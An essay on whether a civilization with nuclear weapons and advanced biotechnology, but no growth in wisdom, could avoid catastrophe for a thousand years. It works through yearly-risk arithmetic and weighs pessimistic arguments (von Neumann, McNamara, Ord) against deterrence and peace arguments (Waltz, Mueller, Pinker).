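# Can Civilization Last a Thousand Years with Today's Dangerous Technology and No Gain in Wisdom?

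## What the question asks and the arithmetic behind it

Nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, could kill a large part of humanity in a day, and advances in biotechnology may make engineered viruses a similar threat. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of very severe harm to civilization as a whole, have asked whether a society with such technology can survive it indefinitely. A narrower question is whether the world could go a thousand years without a catastrophe if it keeps nuclear weapons and advanced biotechnology, improves its technology only in small steps, and becomes no better at managing its own power.

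At the BBC's Reith Lectures in London in January 2016, an audience member asked the physicist Stephen Hawking whether the world would end naturally or man would destroy it first, The New Daily (2016) reported. Hawking was pessimistic, and named nuclear war, global warming and genetically engineered viruses as threats. He said the chance of disaster in any given year might be quite low, but it accumulates, and he considered disaster a "near certainty" over one thousand to ten thousand years. According to BBC News, in *Hawking*, he expected humanity to survive by settling other worlds, though he thought settlement would take at least a hundred years. The thousand-year question excludes that escape, so civilization has to last on Earth with roughly the technology and judgment it has now.

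### What stays the same and what may change

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts possible futures into four classes: status quo, catastrophe, radical technological transformation, and expansion into space. The closest match in the literature to this question's scenario is the status quo trajectory, in which civilization persists in broadly its present state.

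Baum and colleagues admit that what qualifies as the status quo is "a fuzzy and debatable matter". The phrase could refer to the state of the world, so that a future counts if population, wealth and technology stay near their present levels. It could refer to the trend, so that steady growth counts as continuity and a sudden halt does not. It could also refer to how the trend is changing. World population is growing at a decreasing rate, so a future in which growth keeps slowing would continue the status quo in that sense. Baum and colleagues choose a fairly strict reading, which allows no radical change in the state of civilization or its underlying trends and requires civilization's important features to stay recognizable to people alive now.

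Over a thousand years, those two requirements are in tension. An economy that grew by just 1% a year would end the millennium about 21,000 times its present size, which no observer from today would recognize. At 0.1% a year, it would not quite triple. Baum and colleagues think that ordinary trends, compounded for centuries, probably lead somewhere very different from the present, and that it is a matter of interpretation whether today's civilization continues the status quo of a thousand years ago, or even thirty years ago. So the "small steps" in the question have to be very small, closer to better versions of existing tools than to the growth of the last two centuries. Such steps need not make the world safer or more dangerous overall. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that the biotechnology that might produce new viruses could also produce better diagnostics, vaccines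 and antiviral drugs.

The other fixed quantity is collective wisdom, which is a society's ability to foresee the effects of its power, to restrain its use and to coordinate, though authors define it differently. Governments may still sign a treaty or repair a faulty warning system, but the condition excludes a lasting rise in the general quality of such decisions. The boundary is hard to draw because a world that learns something from each crisis is, in one sense, growing wiser. An optimist and a pessimist may disagree about whether civilization can last a thousand years simply because one of them allows more learning under "no gain in wisdom".

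Baum and colleagues think such a world is unlikely to last over the long term, and expect civilization "to either die out or transform". Their argument from the pace of change applies to the next thousand years. Agriculture and industry each remade human life, and technology and society are changing fast now, so some further transformation seems likely fairly soon. Much of their other reasoning concerns periods of millions or billions of years. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the record of mass extinctions is evidence against a billion more years of the present order, but neither fact matters much to the year 3000.

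Bostrom is blunter and calls permanent stasis near the present level "implausible". He calculates that if the world economy kept growing as fast as it had in the half century before he wrote, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100. This is a good reason to doubt that the status quo will last, but a much weaker reason to think it would end in disaster if it did. The phrase "die out or transform" combines two different outcomes, because a civilization that transforms itself has left the status quo without failing. Someone could consistently believe that a thousand years of near-stasis will never happen but would be safe if it did.

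Baum and colleagues are less sure about safety itself. "Perhaps we underestimate the durability of the status quo civilization," they write. Past upheavals may no longer be a guide, they suggest, and present-day civilization may be very resilient to catastrophes or quick to avoid them. They add that it is at least as possible that we overestimate its durability, because people living in a dominant civilization tend to see it as robust. They don't assign a probability to either mistake, so their verdict is a considered judgment and cannot settle what happens within a single millennium.

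### What counts as failure

The answer also depends on how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least ten million people or breaks down civilization. The number follows *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of forecasts that defines a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing at least ten million people. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used a similar threshold of roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (reported in Baum's 2009 review).

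Ten million deaths would be terrible, but it is a low threshold for a threat to civilization. The Second World War killed around 80 million people, so the twentieth century would have failed the test, and civilization went on. A thousand years without any such event is a demanding standard. Someone could expect a status quo world to fail it and still doubt that the failure would end civilization.

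Collapse is worse. Bostrom notes that every historical collapse has been local, with other advanced societies surviving, so a global one would be new. Baum and colleagues distinguish survivors who have lost industry but kept agriculture from survivors who have lost both. Extinction is worse still, and different in kind, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom says an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be a global catastrophe but probably wouldn't cause extinction. He describes the breakdown of global civilization as a "potentially recoverable setback" for humanity as a whole, though the likelihood of recovery is disputed.

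Philosophers also use the term existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could qualify even if it killed no one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says the meaning of the term is not completely clear and surveys several rival definitions.

These outcomes have different probabilities. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, and most catastrophes would fall short of it, so the yearly risk of extinction can't exceed the yearly risk of catastrophe and may be far smaller. Two authors who put "the risk" at 1% and 0.01% a year may not disagree if the first means ten million deaths and the second means human extinction.

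### Survival at a constant yearly risk

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public key cryptography and later studied nuclear war, thinks most people ask about its probability in the wrong way. A probability of war means very little without a time period, so in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a course handout, he asks for the probability per year instead of asking "What is the probability of a nuclear war?"

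Hellman elsewhere pictures each year of nuclear deterrence as the toss of a coin, where tails means that no nuclear war occurred and heads means that one did. The coin may be heavily weighted toward tails. Call the probability of heads *p*. This is the yearly risk, or hazard rate: the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The probability of getting through one year is then 1 − *p*. Getting through two years takes two tails in a row, with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and getting through *T* years takes *T* of them:

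**Probability of survival = (1 − *p*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*pT*)**

The approximation on the right (where e is about 2.718) holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once in the period.

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk only when that total is small. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to roughly 10% over a century. But at 1% a year for a hundred years, multiplication gives 100%, as if war were certain, while the correct figure, given in Hellman's handout, is about 63%. The difference between the two methods matters a good deal over a thousand years.

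| Yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 years | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% (about 1 in 330) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 90% | 37% |
| 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) | 97% | 74% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years, the world must keep the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,440. For a 90% chance, the limit is about 1 in 9,500. These limits apply to the total risk from all sources. When yearly risks are small, the total is very nearly their sum, so 0.05% from nuclear war and 0.05% from engineered pandemics make about 0.1%.

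Hawking's remark is consistent with the table. If "near certainty" means a 95% chance, a yearly risk of about 1 in 330 is enough to reach it within a thousand years, and about 1 in 3,300 is enough within ten thousand. Most people would call either yearly risk "quite low."

Even at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which Hellman calls a "1,000 year time horizon", civilization would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Its chance of survival would fall below 50% after about 693 years. A child born now, with a life expectancy of 78 years, would face a risk of almost 8% within that lifetime. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed the same yearly risk, 0.1%, for human extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, converts this to 9.5% a century. If the risk stayed constant for a thousand years,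 extinction would be more likely than not.

Small disagreements about near-term risk become large over a thousand years. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median nuclear expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a proven record of accuracy on geopolitical questions, put it at 1%. That period was about twenty years. If the same risk applied to each of the fifty such periods in a millennium, the chance of a thousand years without a nuclear catastrophe would be about 8% on the experts' figure and about 60% on the superforecasters'. This calculation only illustrates the arithmetic, since no participant made a forecast for anything like a thousand years. A confident answer would need a precise estimate of yearly risk. An even chance of lasting a thousand years and a 90% chance differ by less than a factor of seven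 in yearly risk, but in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten for his own estimate of the risk of full-scale nuclear war.

All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent, like tosses of a coin. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple, but Hellman himself warns that the risk of nuclear war varies with time. If it does, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the survival probabilities for each year, which depends, to a close approximation, on the sum of the yearly risks. For an even chance of survival, that sum must stay below about 0.69. Thirty-five years at 2% would exceed that limit even if the other 965 years carried no risk. *Survival Strategies*, a 2008 paper, notes that constant yearly odds of survival give no chance of surviving forever, while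 odds that keep improving can, provided the risk falls fast enough.

Some scientists object to putting odds on humanity's survival. When Hawking later gave humanity a thousand years on Earth, John Sterman, of the MIT Sloan School's sustainability initiative, told Live Science, for *How to Avoid Stephen Hawking's Dark Prediction for Humanity*, that survival is "a choice to be made" and not something to lay odds on. He is right that people's decisions raise or lower *p*. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson say humanity was lucky to survive its first 75 years with nuclear weapons, but they insist that the story "has not just been about luck". The thousand-year question, however, assumes that people's decisions get no better, and odds are a reasonable way to express the likely result of a thousand years of decisions of roughly today's quality.

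One view is that a small yearly risk that never goes away will eventually lead to disaster. The former US defense secretary Robert McNamara held that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". Another view is that deterrence, learning and resilience can keep the risk very low or reduce it further. James Schlesinger, also a former defense secretary, expected the United States to need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". A third view is that staying in the present condition is the mistake, because the risk will fall to a lasting low level only after further growth or a deliberate transition moves civilization beyond it.

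## The case that luck runs out

Since the 1950s, scientists, philosophers and at least one former defense secretary have argued that a civilization with nuclear weapons cannot rely on good fortune forever. Most of them stated only part of the reasoning. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Nuclear weapons and advanced biotechnology carry some risk of catastrophe every year.
2. That risk does not shrink unless people deliberately change something.
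3. Small yearly risks add up.
4. The world's survival since 1945 owed something to luck.
5. Wisdom does not grow by itself as fast as power.

If all five premises are true, a civilization that keeps its dangerous technology and never deliberately changes course will eventually suffer a catastrophe. The premises about luck and wisdom mainly support the others. Lucky escapes are evidence that the yearly risk is real, and slow growth in wisdom is a reason to expect it to last. But none of the premises specifies how large the risk is, so we can't use them to estimate when the catastrophe would come. Even if all five were true, a yearly risk of one in a million would leave a 99.9% chance of getting through a thousand years.

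### From von Neumann to Yudkowsky

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, made an early version of the argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He traced the danger to the size of the planet. He argued that the industrial revolution had long been made safer by room to expand into new territory and form larger political units, which absorbed the tensions that new technology created. Machines and communications kept getting faster while human reaction times stayed the same, so people mostly used the added speed to extend their operations over more of the Earth. By 1940, Russia was the only country in continental Europe that could suffer a major military defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons completed the trend, leaving no room on Earth for further expansion.

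Von Neumann wrote that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors." If he was right, better alarms and calmer commanders cannot remove it. It would last as long as rival states with such weapons share one small planet, which means the whole thousand years if current conditions continue. Given the explosive power he expected by 1980, he called the globe "dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". He thought such conditions would have led to war in any recent century, but he considered it presumptuous to say firmly whether they would this time.

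Von Neumann had some hope, because he thought the human species had faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, since the earlier tests took place while the safety factor still existed. He expected no permanent solution, and wrote that the only possible safety is relative and lies in intelligent day-to-day judgment. Over a thousand years, governments would have to exercise that judgment on about 365,000 days.

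Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, warned about the human errors that von Neumann had set aside. In the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, he said the major lesson of the crisis was that the "indefinite" combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations, according to Hellman (2020) in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. Because the combination is indefinite, the length of time matters as much as the fallibility. A fallible government may handle one crisis well, or ten, but McNamara's point is that people go on making mistakes, and sooner or later one of them will involve nuclear weapons. The destruction he predicted is well short of the end of humanity.

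People often credit the philosopher Bertrand Russell with comparing nuclear peace to walking a tightrope. A man may well do it safely for ten minutes, but nobody should expect him to do it for two hundred years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real walker gets tired, whereas each generation of officers and politicians hands over to a fresh one. But even a tireless walker would almost certainly fall if the chance of falling were one in a million every ten minutes, because two hundred years contain about ten million such periods. Deterrence may be much safer or much less safe than that, and we can't tell which from the comparison. Russell wanted the world to stop running this risk, and in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he argued that the nuclear threat would last until nations gave up war altogether.

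Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set a stricter standard in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People who did not age would be no more likely to die in a given year at a hundred than at fifteen, but accidents would still eventually kill them. To live for a million years, such a person would have to give up driving, flying and even crossing the street. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in the same position. It does not age, but it now faces the prospect of nuclear war and engineered viruses every year, so it must drive each risk down "to nearly zero". Human institutions have seldom been that competent. He concludes that the game was "lost from the beginning" if future minds show the same mixture of foolishness and wisdom as the people in history books.

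Yudkowsky, however, considers a million years, not a thousand. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million, while for a thousand years 1 in 1,440 is enough. Roughly 1 in 3,000 American fifteen-year-olds dies each year, and at that rate his unaging person would have about a 70% chance of living to a thousand. Yudkowsky allows that an unchanged humanity might survive another decade or even another century, and he rules out another million years. His argument doesn't settle whether it could survive another thousand.

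### Power without wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan is the best-known source for the premise about wisdom. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) quotes a passage in which Sagan granted that many dangers come from science and technology, but thought the deeper cause was that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". By wisdom he meant, roughly, consideration and foresight. He imagined the same thing happening on many planets, where some civilizations would limit what they did and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others would perish. Philosophers have since used his phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period.

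Wisdom may lag behind physical power because people learn mostly by trial and error. In Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), Hellman argues that for 99.9% of human history, people could wait for direct evidence of a mistake before correcting it. The results were sometimes horrendous, as in the two world wars, but they never threatened the species. In the last 0.1%, physical power has grown so great that the first direct evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

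This argument explains more than a general complaint about human folly, but it applies most strongly to extinction, because a false alarm, a small outbreak or a war that kills millions leaves survivors who can learn from it. Some critics also doubt that "wisdom" explains much. Hellman and Sagan were describing a gap between power and wisdom that widens as technology advances quickly. In a world that progresses only in small steps, power would grow slowly too, so the gap might stay about as wide as it is now. The yearly risk would then stay roughly level, and whether civilization lasted a thousand years would depend on whether that level was low enough.

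### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the fullest version of the argument, with numerical estimates. He holds that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" while its power has grown enormously. As an example of luck, he cites a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis that happened to carry a senior officer who refused to let its captain fire a nuclear torpedo. Ord thinks the evidence that has emerged since the Cold War shows the world only barely avoided nuclear war, even though such a war is in nobody's interest and one might expect leaders always to back down in time.

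Toby Ord's best guess is that the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one. If power keeps outgrowing wisdom, he expects the risk to be higher in each later century. At anything like this level, he writes, "we cannot survive many centuries". The dangerous period must therefore end fairly soon, either because humanity reduces the risk or because it destroys itself.

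If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The chance of survival would fall below one half during the fourth century. The equivalent yearly risk is about 1 in 550.

By contrast, if the risk per century stayed at Ord's figure for the twentieth century, 1 in 100, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 90%. That is slightly too high, because nuclear weapons existed for only the second half of the century. If the whole 1% belongs to the 55 years after 1945, the chance falls to about 83%. So, on Ord's numbers, a world that stayed as dangerous as the Cold War would probably get through the millennium without an existential catastrophe. Even if avoiding nuclear war took a great deal of luck, avoiding extinction took much less. Ord's alarming total comes from the risk he expects new technology to add.

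In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his original guesses for the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. The status quo trajectory excludes changes as radical as machines taking control of the world from humanity, so most of the AI risk does not apply to the thousand-year question. If pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were the only dangers and stayed at Ord's levels, the chance of ten centuries without an existential catastrophe would be about 70%. It might be higher, since Ord's guess for pandemics assumes a century in which biotechnology advances quickly.

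That 70% covers only extinction and permanent ruin. The chance of avoiding any event that kills ten million people must be lower, perhaps far lower. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is only 1 in 1,000 partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction. That estimate is compatible with a substantial chance of such a war.

The estimates are also one person's judgment. Ord says they cannot be precise and are open to revision. He gives them because a phrase such as "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. They help show what his view implies, but they add little independent evidence that it is correct.

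### How Ord has revised the picture

In the 2024 talk, Ord said which way the risks had moved but gave no new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed by that much.

Climate risk was down for two reasons. The world was heading for lower emissions than the worst scenarios assumed, partly because people had acted. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less probable. Ord points out that cutting emissions lowered the risk, while the better estimate showed that it had been lower all along.

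Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had also withdrawn from the field. The number of warheads had been falling since 1986, but Ord now thought it would most likely rise.

The change in pandemic risk was mixed. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, although the expert consensus had been that even one would take at least a couple of years. But many people in biosecurity had expected governments to spend heavily on defenses against the next pandemic, at least until the memory faded, and Ord found British and American spending disappointing from the start. He also mentions a hypothesis that public health agencies once knew how to manage such a crisis but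 lost the skill through decades without practice. If that is right, a society can lose wisdom it once had. He judged the change in AI risk mixed too.

Ord still expects humanity to survive. He reasons that people can reduce the largest risks because people create them, and he thinks they will. He believes new norms, treaties and institutions could bring substantial progress within decades toward what he calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. His optimism is consistent with his warning, because his warning is about what happens if humanity does not change. The thousand-year question is about that same case, so someone who fully shares Ord's hopes for the real world could still expect the status quo world to fail.

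### A prediction that failed

C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a scientist, put a date on the argument. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960 that if the arms race continued and more countries joined it, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. The arms race did continue, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A single accidental explosion would have fulfilled Snow's prediction, but apart from tests, no nuclear weapon exploded in that decade, and none has since.

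How much this counts against the pessimists depends on the yearly risk they have in mind. If Snow's "certainty" meant a 95% chance within ten years, he was assuming a risk of about 26% a year. The table shows how likely a run of years without a nuclear explosion would be at that risk and at lower ones.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 60 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | about 1 in 64 million |
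| 10% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Sixty quiet years are close to impossible if Snow was right about the risk, and very unlikely at 10% a year. Hellman uses the same calculation to argue that 10% is almost surely too high for full-scale nuclear war, although he says the figure might need to be reconsidered if McNamara was right about luck. At 1% a year, sixty quiet years are slightly more likely than not, and at 0.1% they are very likely.

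Someone who began by thinking a 10% and a 1% annual risk of catastrophe equally likely should, after sixty years without one, favor 1% by about 300 to 1. The same evidence favors 0.1% over 1% by less than 2 to 1, and it barely separates 0.1% from 0.01%. But these low figures are the ones that matter over a thousand years. At 0.3% a year, civilization would have about an 84% chance of avoiding catastrophe for any given sixty years but only a 5% chance of avoiding it for a thousand. The failure of Snow's prediction is therefore strong evidence against his version of the argument but very weak evidence against McNamara's.

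If sixty quiet years are about as likely with a yearly risk of 0.3% as with one of 0.01%, they give no reason to believe the pessimists' higher figure either. Snow was also confident, and he presented his conclusion as a matter of statistics. Anyone who now says that disaster is nearly certain within a thousand years needs evidence beyond the statistics for the size of the yearly risk.

### The premise that carries the most weight

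Nobody seriously disputes that small risks add up, and few would say the risk from nuclear weapons and biotechnology is zero. The argument depends most on the premise that the risk does not shrink unless people deliberately change something. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%. If it stays there, the chance of a thousand years without catastrophe is 0.004%. If it halves every fifty years, the chance is about 48%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

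Von Neumann, McNamara and Hellman each give a reason for the risk to persist: the planet is too small for its weapons, people keep making mistakes, and they can no longer learn by trial and error. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall to zero, but weaker reasons to think it will stay at any particular level. Ord's revisions suggest that it can change noticeably within five years. By his account, nuclear risk rose after a long decline in the number of warheads, so a period of falling risk may not last.

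A pessimist can accept that the risk will rise and fall, as long as it averages more than 1 in 1,440 a year over the thousand years, the level at which civilization has even odds of surviving.

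## The case that stability can hold

Most defenders of the present order think peace among nuclear powers depends on fear of retaliation, a dislike of war that has already spread, a norm against using nuclear weapons, and safeguards that engineers can build. None of these obviously requires people to grow wiser. Pessimists expect that people who keep making mistakes will eventually make a fatal one, and these defenders don't count on better judgment to prevent it.

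### Fear of retaliation

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made the best-known case that nuclear weapons keep the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself. Leaders often gamble on conventional wars because they can hope to win and expect to survive a loss. But a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so an attacker may lose everything even while winning. The defender needs only a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that can survive a surprise attack and hit back. Waltz thought this was easy to arrange because warheads are small and governments can hide and move them. He notes that in 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba if it struck them, but would not guarantee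 100%.

Waltz thought the possibility of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, even without certainty, because an attacker who guessed wrong could lose its cities. He also thought this made good leadership less important. In his view, rulers don't have to calculate well, or even be rational in any demanding sense, as long as they are unwilling to run catastrophic risks. His examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom many people considered irrational. Both became cautious when punishment might have cost them power. Waltz believed the threat of nuclear retaliation would almost surely have restrained Hitler in the 1930s. A ruler facing certain defeat is a harder case, but Waltz expected other countries to avoid driving a nuclear power to that point.

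Waltz called the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union "indestructible". In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, which he wrote before the Soviet collapse, he said the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero". If he was right, a world that never grew wiser could still avoid nuclear war, because its leaders would only have to keep fearing the loss of their cities.

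States with nuclear weapons have fought one another, although Waltz claimed in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that they never had. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested warheads, and exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025. All three conflicts stayed limited, which supports a weaker claim that nuclear states avoid all-out war with each other. They also show that such states sometimes take risks that Waltz's reasoning suggests they would avoid.

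Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, argues in *Ward Wilson Wednesdays* (2013) that leaders in several Cold War crises took aggressive steps when deterrence theory predicted they would back off. The threat of punishment for a crime is useful even if it often fails to deter, but nuclear deterrence has to work almost every time. Suppose the world faces one grave crisis a decade, or a hundred in a thousand years. If leaders have a 99% chance of pulling back in each crisis, the chance of getting through all hundred is only 37%. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99.9% chance of pulling back each time.

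Waltz accepted that there could never be a guarantee. He also attributed peace partly to there being only two great powers, each of which knew whom to watch and could judge the other's strength. In 1981 he expected that arrangement to last, but the Soviet Union dissolved ten years later. China now has about 620 warheads and more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. If having only two great powers did much to keep the peace, the Cold War is weaker evidence about the next thousand years than Waltz's conclusion suggests.

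### Deterrence without an end date

In a 2009 interview, James Schlesinger said that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity." Hellman quotes this remark as an example of the view that the present risk is acceptable. Strictly speaking, Schlesinger was talking about need, and someone could think that deterrence will always be necessary and also that it will fail one day.

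The argument for permanent deterrence is stronger when the alternative is abolition. Waltz thought that if governments agreed to give up nuclear weapons, each would have reason to cheat, because warheads are easy to hide and the others might be cheating too. Once any state feared for its existence, states would rush to rearm. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling: "Short of universal brain surgery, nothing can erase the memory of weapons". On this view, keeping nuclear weapons openly is safer than agreeing to abolish them.

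That may be true, and it is a good reason to be wary of abolition, but the safest available policy could still be too dangerous to continue for a thousand years. Hellman suggests that the highest acceptable yearly risk might depend on how long people have to live with it, so a risk they could tolerate for a decade may be too high for a century.

### Reasons for peace besides the bomb

John Mueller, another American political scientist, argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would probably have avoided a third world war without the bomb. They remembered the second, which was horrifying enough to deter them. The two strongest countries had won that war and were fairly content with the result. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to open conquest. They also knew how much American industry could produce, since it had sent them more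 than 400,000 trucks during the war. Even if they had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing for another long war of attrition.

Mueller saw a much older trend behind the peace, which he called "Hollandization". The Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition in 1713 and Sweden followed in 1721, long before nuclear weapons existed. After the First World War, most Europeans stopped seeing war as natural or noble. By 1988, with a few minor exceptions such as the Falklands War, the 48 richest countries had gone more than forty years without fighting one another. Nuclear weapons can't explain why Spain and Italy stayed at peace. Mueller concluded that war among developed countries was becoming obsolete, and that changes in the arms balance mattered about as little as gaining or losing $1,000 does to a millionaire.

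He also listed ways the trend could reverse. Countries might grow discontented, later generations might forget the lessons of the world wars, and leaders might again believe that wars can be small and cheap. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the last possibility, since Moscow apparently expected a quick victory and got a long war of attrition. The Dutch example is also limited, because three centuries is less than a third of a thousand years, and Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940 even though the Dutch had lost interest in great-power war.

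Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since North Vietnam had none of its own. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that leaders gradually came to see using nuclear weapons first as wrong, not merely unwise. Senior officials in the Eisenhower administration disliked this attitude and wanted people to treat the bomb like any other weapon, but public opinion and diplomacy strengthened it.

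A norm like this suits a world without further gains in wisdom, because each generation can inherit it without working it out again. But it can weaken. Waltz notes that American officials considered using nuclear weapons in the Middle East after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, though he adds that planning to use them is very different from deciding to. No one has yet broken the taboo, so we don't know whether a single use would discredit nuclear weapons or make the next use easier.

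The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the broadest case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argues that most kinds of violence, from murder to war, have declined over long stretches of history. He credits governments that keep order, trade that gives people a reason to keep each other alive, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers, and better reasoning. The last two look a lot like collective wisdom, so a world that gained no more wisdom could keep the progress Pinker describes but couldn't count on those two causes to reduce violence further.

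In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker says that people who put a probability on a very rare event in a complex system are mostly reporting their own confidence. He doesn't claim to know that the yearly risk is tiny, and he accepts that extreme events are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. If he is right about such estimates, they can't show that the world is either safe or doomed. There is a separate dispute over whether the statistics of war show a lasting change.

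Waltz and Mueller disagree about why the great powers stayed at peace, but both may have been partly right. If fear of retaliation and dislike of war could each keep 99 crises in 100 from becoming wars, and they failed independently, only one crisis in 10,000 would lead to war. The chance of getting through a hundred crises without war would be about 99%. But the two would often fail together, because a leader reckless enough to want a major war is also more likely to gamble that nobody will retaliate.

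### Safer weapons and smaller stockpiles

Governments have also reduced particular dangers without becoming generally wiser. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. During the 1960s the United States began fitting warheads with coded locks so that a crew or a thief could not arm them without authorization. American designers adopted a standard that a detonation at any single point in a warhead's conventional explosive should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a significant nuclear explosion. Later, they gave many warheads explosives that are less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. Future governments have to maintain these improvements, but they don't need to be wiser than their predecessors to do so.

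The number of nuclear weapons has also fallen. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated with figures for 2026) puts the total at about 70,300 warheads at its peak in 1986 and about 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of 83%. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s.

That total is still declining, but the number of usable weapons is rising again. The table gives the estimates from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

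| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired and awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 additional usable warheads, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate. China, India and North Korea account for the rest. The total number of warheads fell only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling weapons they had already retired. Their stock of retired warheads fell by 265 during 2025, to 2,362. At that pace, the stock would run out in about nine years unless the two countries retired more. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber the ones being dismantled.

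New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) warned shortly beforehand that this would leave the two countries without such limits for the first time since 1972. They could then deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

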